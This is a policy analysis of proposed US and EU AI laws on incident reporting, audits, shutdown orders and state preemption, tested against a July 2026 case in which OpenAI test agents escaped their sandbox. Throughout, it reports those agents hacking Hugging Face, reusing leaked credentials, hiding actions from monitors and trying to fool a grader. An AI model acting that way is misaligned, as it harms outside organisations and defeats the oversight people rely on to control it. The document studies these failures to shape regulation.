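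Under the FRONTIER Act, the reporting period begins when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This is better than waiting for certainty, but it doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. In June, OpenAI's on-call responders knew more about what the agents were doing than its leaders did. If only leaders' knowledge counts, a company can delay its reports, even unintentionally, by keeping its leaders badly informed. The law should count a responder's knowledge as the company's.

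A law can also require reports too early. Security tools produce many alerts, most of them harmless. If one alert in 50 pointed to a real escape, a law that required a report for each alert would give officials 49 false alarms for every useful warning, and they might soon stop reading carefully. In June, responders had already investigated the alert, traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and seen what the agents were doing. If the reporting deadline were counted from when staff confirm that an agent has gone beyond its permitted systems, the count would have started in June, and companies would not have to report every alert.

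### Could the recipient have acted in time?

A report on June 30 would have reached officials a week before OpenAI restarted its hacking tests, but the Independence Day holiday would have left them only three full working days. A report on Wednesday, July 8 would have given them two full working days before agents got into Hugging Face's servers early on Saturday. That is enough time to make a phone call, but probably not to investigate formally.

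None of the agencies that would receive reports under these proposals had a power that clearly fit the situation. California's Office of Emergency Services cannot halt a test. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could restrict a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Agents scanning OpenAI's own network would not have met that standard, which uses the same casualty and damage thresholds as SB 53. The Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security stronger powers over incidents, but structured tests would not count as incidents.

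An official could still have asked OpenAI why the run was continuing and whether the shared server could reach the internet. An office with experts in AI agents might have thought to ask, while a general emergency office might have filed the report away without following up. Writing the report could also have helped OpenAI, even without a quick government response. If the form had required one person to list all related events, that person might have connected the company's scattered warnings before July 7, though this is speculative.

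The FRONTIER Act's reporting section and Moran's reporting bill require developers to report incidents to the government, but not to notify the companies their agents have attacked. A better rule would require developers to notify a target within hours of identifying it. Notice would have been useful to Hugging Face in May, when OpenAI's agents were already using leaked credentials on its site, although OpenAI would first have had to realise this was happening.

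Hugging Face knew about the July attack before OpenAI did. The FRONTIER Act would let a victim report an incident as a member of the public, but it would require officials to review reports only if they came from developers. Had the Act been in force in July, officials could have ignored a report from the only company that knew it was under attack. Officials should also have to review reports from affected organisations.

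Lawmakers would also have to decide how many offices a developer must notify. The FRONTIER Act would replace state reporting duties with a federal one, although Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan now wants to keep state laws that are more protective. Reporting to one office saves the company time during an emergency, but if that office misses a warning, no other office has a copy. The bill reduces this risk by letting state attorneys general sign up for copies.

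### Serious-incident reports in the European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Companies can follow a code of practice under which the first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025). The developer then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If the July attack had qualified as a serious incident and the reporting period had started on July 20, the first report would have been due after the attack, between July 22 and August 4.

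The European approach handles follow-up reporting better. A company can send the few facts it has and correct them later, whereas a single deadline forces it to choose between a quick report and an accurate one. The final report must include the chain of events and the root cause. Moran's bill also requires supplementary reports but does not set dates for them.

The code also requires companies to look beyond their own systems for incidents, by checking news reports, research papers and incident databases. OpenAI knew of the attack by July 17. If it had been required to check such news against its recent test runs, it might have traced the attack to its own agents two or three days sooner.

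### What the public should see

American proposals mostly keep incident reports secret. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the confidential reporting in the June draft resembles the approach in state laws. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would give Congress and the president anonymised totals each year, starting in 2028. There are so few frontier developers that readers could probably identify the company behind any unusual case. Anonymity would therefore protect companies less than it seems to, and it would remove details that other developers need.

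Full publication can also be dangerous. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in JFrog's Artifactory, which other organisations also use, so publishing the method before JFrog had repaired the software would have helped human attackers copy it. OpenAI first disclosed that such a flaw existed without naming the vendor or the bug, then named the product and described the methods in August. A law could require the same sequence, with a private warning to the software maker first and a public account once a repair is available.

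Details of how a company monitors its models may need to stay private for longer. The July agents drew on the published ExploitGym paper when they tried to fool the grader, and a precise public account of what a monitor missed could help later agents in the same way. A company has much less reason to hide the number of runs, the general cause, the harm and how long it took to notice.

### How much protection should a report carry?

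A company will write a more candid report if nobody can use it against the company in court. The AI Incident Reporting Act would bar anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer that filed it. It would also bar governments from using the information in the report to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Officials could still use the information to prevent a risk to national security or public safety.

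These rules could conflict. If Commerce had learned from a report that agents had taken over OpenAI's server and had ordered the company to stop testing, the order would have prevented a risk but also regulated the company. OpenAI could have challenged the order as regulation while the tests continued. The bill should state that officials may always use a report to stop a dangerous run.

Despite this protection, a court could still hold a developer liable based on information obtained independently, so California could still use Hugging Face's own logs. But the state could not have used OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control in its complaint if it had received that count only through a protected report.

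The FRONTIER Act provides for confidential filing, but its reporting section does not bar the use of reports as evidence. State attorneys general who sign up for copies could also sue developers that break the section's rules, which gives lawyers a reason to keep reports short. The AI Kill Switch Act takes a middle course by making voluntary disclosure one factor that can affect a penalty. That seems closer to the right balance, because it rewards a company for reporting without making the facts unusable as evidence.

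### Who should investigate?

A report records what the company believes happened, so someone else has to check it. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, a 2025 proposal, would have developers notify a government agency, which would then help change their security and safety procedures. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan has proposed an independent AI safety agency and mandatory breach reporting, according to Crowell & Moring. Cantwell would require developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to investigate serious incidents.

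None of the measures in the comparison table appears to create an independent investigation board like the National Transportation Safety Board in American aviation. That board finds the causes of accidents, while the Federal Aviation Administration writes and enforces the rules. The separation matters because a regulator that approved a faulty safeguard has a reason to play down its part in the failure. An AI board could also set its own terms, which METR and Redwood could not do.

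Such a board would need authority over evidence from the first day, including access to the model, which METR and Redwood never had. The Kill Switch Act would make a company preserve a model's weights and activity records, but only after an emergency order. A reporting law could impose that duty as soon as a reportable event occurs, at little cost to the company.

The board would also need AI tools that companies under investigation do not control. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its attack logs with Anthropic's Claude models, but Anthropic's safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained live attack code. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. METR and Redwood had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models they were investigating.

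A board could not examine every report this closely. The three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI examining one week of activity, which comes to 18 person-days, not counting the write-up. At that rate, 80 cases would take 1,440 person-days, more than six people could work in a year. The board would do better to investigate a few serious or puzzling cases thoroughly and leave the reporting agency to count the rest.

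## Bills in Congress for audits, release limits and shutdown orders

Under the reporting bills, officials would learn about a breakout. Other proposals in Congress would let an official or a court respond to one by ordering a shutdown, requiring an audit, limiting a release or awarding damages. The July breakout is a hard case for all of these proposals because it mainly involved an unreleased model in an internal test.

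| Proposal | Power it would create | Would it reach an unreleased model in an internal test? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Homeland Security could order a shutdown after an incident | Probably not, because of an exemption for testing |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Audits, and Commerce Department orders to suspend a model | Yes, but only a very large danger justifies an order |
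| AI Safety Board bill | Government access to models before release | Doubtful for a model with no planned release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A court could halt a model at the government's request | Unclear, and July's damage was too small |
| AI Agent Accountability Act and CLAIM Act | Lawsuits over hacking by agents | Probably, but only after the harm |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban, and a pause in advanced development | The pause probably would |

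### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, according to U.S. House records. OpenAI had accepted responsibility for the attack two days earlier. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office argues that no law guarantees that AI companies can shut down a powerful model once it escapes human control.

The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules requiring companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. If the department found that a "covered incident" had occurred, it could order any of these steps after consulting the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

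The bill would probably not have covered the July attack, because it has a testing exemption and ExploitGym was a structured test. Without the exemption, the attack would probably have counted as an incident. The bill defines an incident as a model pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, or hiding its actions from monitoring, even if nobody is harmed, and the July agents did both.

The bill might cover the research model even though OpenAI had not released it, but Broadband Breakfast suggests otherwise. The text posted by the U.S. House of Representatives defines a covered system only by its computing cost, which must exceed $100 million. The requirement that such a system be offered to others only has to be met by the company, and OpenAI sells several models, so officials could argue that its research model was covered too. The attack also involved a product, GPT-5.6 Sol, which PYMNTS's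 *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* names as one of the two models involved.

The revenue test could cause more trouble. A company is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. Unless officials treat a whole product line as one system, a company might not be covered on the basis of a new model until the year after its release, or later. Homeland Security could correct this, because the bill tells it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. The bill does not give the department the same power over the definition of an incident, so only Congress could remove the testing exemption.

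Even without the exemption, a kill switch would have addressed only part of what went wrong. OpenAI's staff could already stop a test and chose not to in June. The bill could have added an outside official able to overrule them, but that official would still have needed to hear about the June alarm.

The penalties are much larger than California's. A company that broke the rules could owe $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day. At the higher rate, a company at the $500 million revenue threshold would owe that amount in 25 days. But a violation caused by a technical defect would not count if the company fixed it within 30 days, so a company might owe nothing for a shutdown mechanism that failed when needed.

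### Audits and emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, the same day as the Kill Switch Act, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Crowell & Moring gives a June date, which probably refers to an earlier draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the 269-page discussion draft that the two sponsors released on June 4. Much of the FRONTIER Act therefore predates the July attack.

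The bill does apply inside a company. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. This would be a real change from California's SB 53, which leaves each company to write its own rules. However, the topics listed in the U.S. House of Representatives text do not include sandboxes. The security item covers protecting a model's weights from theft or tampering, not containing agents. The Under Secretary could add a containment requirement but would not have to.

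Each year, a large developer would have to hire an outside auditor to check whether it had followed its own framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether the framework was good enough. That organisation would report at least every six months, and its reviews would include models used only inside the company.

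Developers would choose and pay both reviewers, an arrangement Representative Casar criticised in the White House accord. The bill limits the problem by banning financial ties and letting the government revoke a verifier's licence. It also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. This protection should attract more firms to the work, but it leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for a careless assessment.

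If OpenAI had reported the June alarm as a loss of control, the Under Secretary could have ordered an extra assessment at once. But neither the assessor nor the Under Secretary could have made OpenAI stop testing until the assessment was finished.

The standard for these assessments is also poorly suited to incidents like the one in July. A verifier would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, which is defined by the same thresholds as in SB 53. Suppose agents were likely to break out of a sandbox and do $200 million of damage to other companies, but no more. The verifier could still approve the sandbox, because damage below the $1 billion threshold would not count.

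The same threshold limits emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the process has two stages:

- A provisional order could follow a preliminary judgement and would last up to 45 days. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent.
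- A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only after a new finding.

Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. This would stop a company from making small changes to a suspended model and running it under another name.

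The Secretary could act before the damage occurred, but only if a risk on that scale were foreseeable. An order would have been easiest to justify during the attack, because Hugging Face supplies models to many other developers. But neither OpenAI nor the Commerce Department knew about the attack until it was over.

The bill would also make this process the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI considers it a serious problem for the government to rely on powers that were not designed for frontier AI and give the company no due process. The June export order that led Anthropic to switch off two models had both faults. If officials had issued it because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the bill would have made it unenforceable. Companies would get a hearing and a written explanation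 in such cases, but officials could no longer use a blunt order to act quickly.

The bill delays the reviews but not the emergency power. If Congress had passed it on the day it was introduced, the first yearly audits would have been due in July 2027. The verifiers' assessments would have been due in January 2028 at the earliest, because the department would have had 180 days to write licensing rules and companies would then have had a year to hire a verifier.

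Trahan published an outline of a revised bill on November 19, but *Broadband Breakfast* reported a week later that the text had not been released. Lau and colleagues cite *Politico*'s report that the new version would expand incident reporting. Companies would also face disclosure and audit duties over recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to develop its own successors largely without people. Neither account mentions a sandbox standard or a lower threshold for emergency orders, the two changes that would have mattered most in July.

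### Access before release, and halts ordered by a court

In September, Senator Cruz blocked a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board with access to models before release. Such access lets outsiders find a dangerous ability before customers do. Pre-release access would have helped little with the July attack, because the research model had no release date and GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. To help in that case, a board would have needed access from the time a company began using a model internally.

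Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, who may become chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed the SAFE AI Act. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models, and would ban software meant to bypass AI safety controls. Depending on its wording, the ban could hamper capability evaluations.

Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to ask a court to halt a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act first and defend the order afterwards. Anthropic has reason to prefer a judge, given its experience with the export order in June. But going to court takes time, and the July attack moved quickly.

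The draft's $1 billion damage threshold is a bigger obstacle, since the harm at Hugging Face was far smaller. The outside evaluators, who would have to report imminent dangers, might have been more useful, but only if they had been watching the research environment.

### Lawsuits over hacking by agents

Two bills would let victims sue when agents hack them. The AI Agent Accountability Act comes from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and the CLAIM Act from Trahan. Crowell & Moring writes that both would apply to companies that operate agents as well as those that develop them. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator in July.

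The bills differ mainly in whether the company's precautions matter. Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, OpenAI could argue that its limits on the models' hacking skills were reasonable for a test, but that argument would not help under Trahan's stricter approach. Either bill would let Hugging Face bring a claim without proving intent, which the main federal hacking law requires.

Neither bill would have stopped the attack once it had begun. The prospect of a lawsuit might have made OpenAI more cautious when it restarted its tests on July 7, but the reported damage was small, and any award would probably have been small too.

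Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act could make such lawsuits easier to decide. It would direct NIST to write standards for using AI agents securely within an organisation, with several layers of protection in case one fails. Of these bills, it comes closest to setting a standard for the sandbox. NIST standards are usually voluntary, but courts often treat published standards as evidence of what a careful company would do. A developer that ignored them would find it harder to argue that its precautions were reasonable.

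### The proposed ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the September bill in which Senator Sanders and Representative Casar proposed their ban and pause. As Crowell & Moring describes it, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to:

- speed up AI research and development;
- get into secured digital or physical systems without permission;
- keep running when a person tries to shut it down.

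The July agents clearly met the second criterion. If meeting one of the three were enough, the ban would cover models that companies already run, and the word "superintelligence" would be misleading. If a system had to meet all three, the ban would be much narrower, and the July attack would not settle whether it covered those agents, because OpenAI's staff were able to stop the runs.

A pause already in force might have prevented OpenAI from training the research model at all, and no other bill would have applied that early. But the pause would also have stopped a great deal of work unrelated to the package server. A rule against restarting tests after agents had taken over that server would have stopped far less.

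Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. It would also create criminal penalties for AI company employees who disable technical safeguards. Developers often run capability evaluations with the filters off, so the bill could make ordinary safety testing a crime unless it includes an exception for these evaluations.

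### OpenAI's request and the Senate talks

OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules in September, but it had already proposed a federal framework on June 2, more than a month before the attack. Sam Altman met congressional leaders that same week. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the framework.

The September request could cover much of what went wrong in July if the "testing standards" OpenAI wants applied to the test environment. If they covered only which abilities a company has to measure, they would lead to more hacking tests without making those tests safer. OpenAI's August request to California was more specific on this point.

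Senators were meanwhile discussing a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. This duty could apply to internal tests as easily as to products, and it would not depend on a definition of "incident" or "release". The decision to restart tests on July 7 would have been an obvious thing to examine under it. But if courts enforced the duty only after something had gone wrong, developers would have to wait for several judgments to learn what it required.

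The talks stalled by the end of September, before getting that far. On September 15, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive while President Trump still opposed regulation. A day later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, wrote that the window to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut", although a few senators were still trying.

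### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

Many of these bills face the same dispute over whether a federal law should replace state AI laws. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling stops them from requiring more. If Congress gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, a state could still require a report within 24 hours under a floor, but not under a ceiling.

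The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from setting stricter rules than its own on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The June draft would have blocked a wider range of state laws, but only for three years, while the July bill's restriction has no expiry date.

The bill would not override general laws, so California could continue its suit against OpenAI. A state might also be able to set a sandbox standard, because a rule on how to run a test is not obviously about disclosure, audits or reporting, though developers would dispute this. Another clause protects state rules on the use of AI only if they place no training or evaluation obligations on developers, which suggests the sponsors wanted to keep states out of testing.

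The ceiling also seems to take effect before the federal rules do. The ban on state requirements has no start date, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. The federal reporting system could take another 180 days, and developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. In the meantime, California might be unable to enforce SB 53 even though no federal duties had replaced it. California could argue that the bill blocks only "new" obligations and that SB 53 is already in force, but the sponsors' summary suggests otherwise. Congress could avoid the problem by delaying the ceiling until the federal duties begin.

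Supporters of a ceiling want developers to have one set of rules. Under a floor, the strictest state can in practice set the rule for the whole country, because a developer is unlikely to build a different test environment for each state. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, reports that the White House asked Congress in March to override state laws that "impose undue burdens" and opposed a new federal body to regulate AI broadly. This would remove state rules without putting much in their place, while the FRONTIER Act at least offers a replacement.

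Opponents doubt that Congress would keep a national rule up to date. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws. A group of 203 state legislators, including 98 Republicans, asked Congress on June 16 to remove the ceiling from the June draft, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

One of those Republicans was Doug Fiefia of Utah. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that his frontier AI bill passed a Utah House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to it. The FRONTIER Act's ceiling would also have blocked the core of that bill.

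Whether federal law should set a ceiling on state AI rules or a floor that states can exceed depends largely on how quickly federal agencies act. CIRCIA, the 2022 cyber-reporting law, still had no final rule in force by mid-November 2026, while California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it. If those timelines are typical, a ceiling would leave long gaps whenever the technology changed. A floor would let states fill those gaps, but it would also lead to uneven rules and more paperwork.

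The dispute also threatens the deal behind the FRONTIER Act. The Institute for Law & AI writes that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state laws before he persuaded Trahan. Her November outline would keep more protective state laws and override only weaker ones, which would take away much of what Obernolte wanted from the deal. He had not agreed to the changes by December 1, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

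Lieu also favors a federal minimum standard and would reject a maximum. He accepts that federal rules can override state ones once Congress has set a reasonable standard. He is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. From January they will decide which bills get hearings, but most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. If every member voted, overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

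Some Republicans support these bills. By October 5 the Kill Switch Act's cosponsors included Moran and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, along with nine Democrats, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9917* (2026). Crowell & Moring counts 11 cosponsors from both parties for the FRONTIER Act.

Lau and colleagues write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy, citing an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll figure of 56%. But the question combined two subjects. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills and land rather than escaping agents. The responses also don't show which policy voters wanted, since a voter who feared losing to China and one who wanted a ban on superintelligence could both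 have called AI a major factor.

Hendrix reports that an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, conducted before the July attack, found that 65% of Americans said government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. The attack therefore cannot explain the result. The survey shows broad support for more regulation of some kind, but not for any of these bills.

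Democrats have not agreed on whether to create a separate committee for AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own committees' authority. On December 1, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not taken a public position on the idea.

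State governments may act sooner. Democrats gained full control of six more states and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. This makes the ceiling dispute more important, because more states may now want to pass frontier AI laws that a ceiling would block.

Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January expire, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post on November 18, wants the Kill Switch Act passed before then. On November 26 the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Crowell & Moring thought Congress might act on AI chip exports in the remaining weeks.
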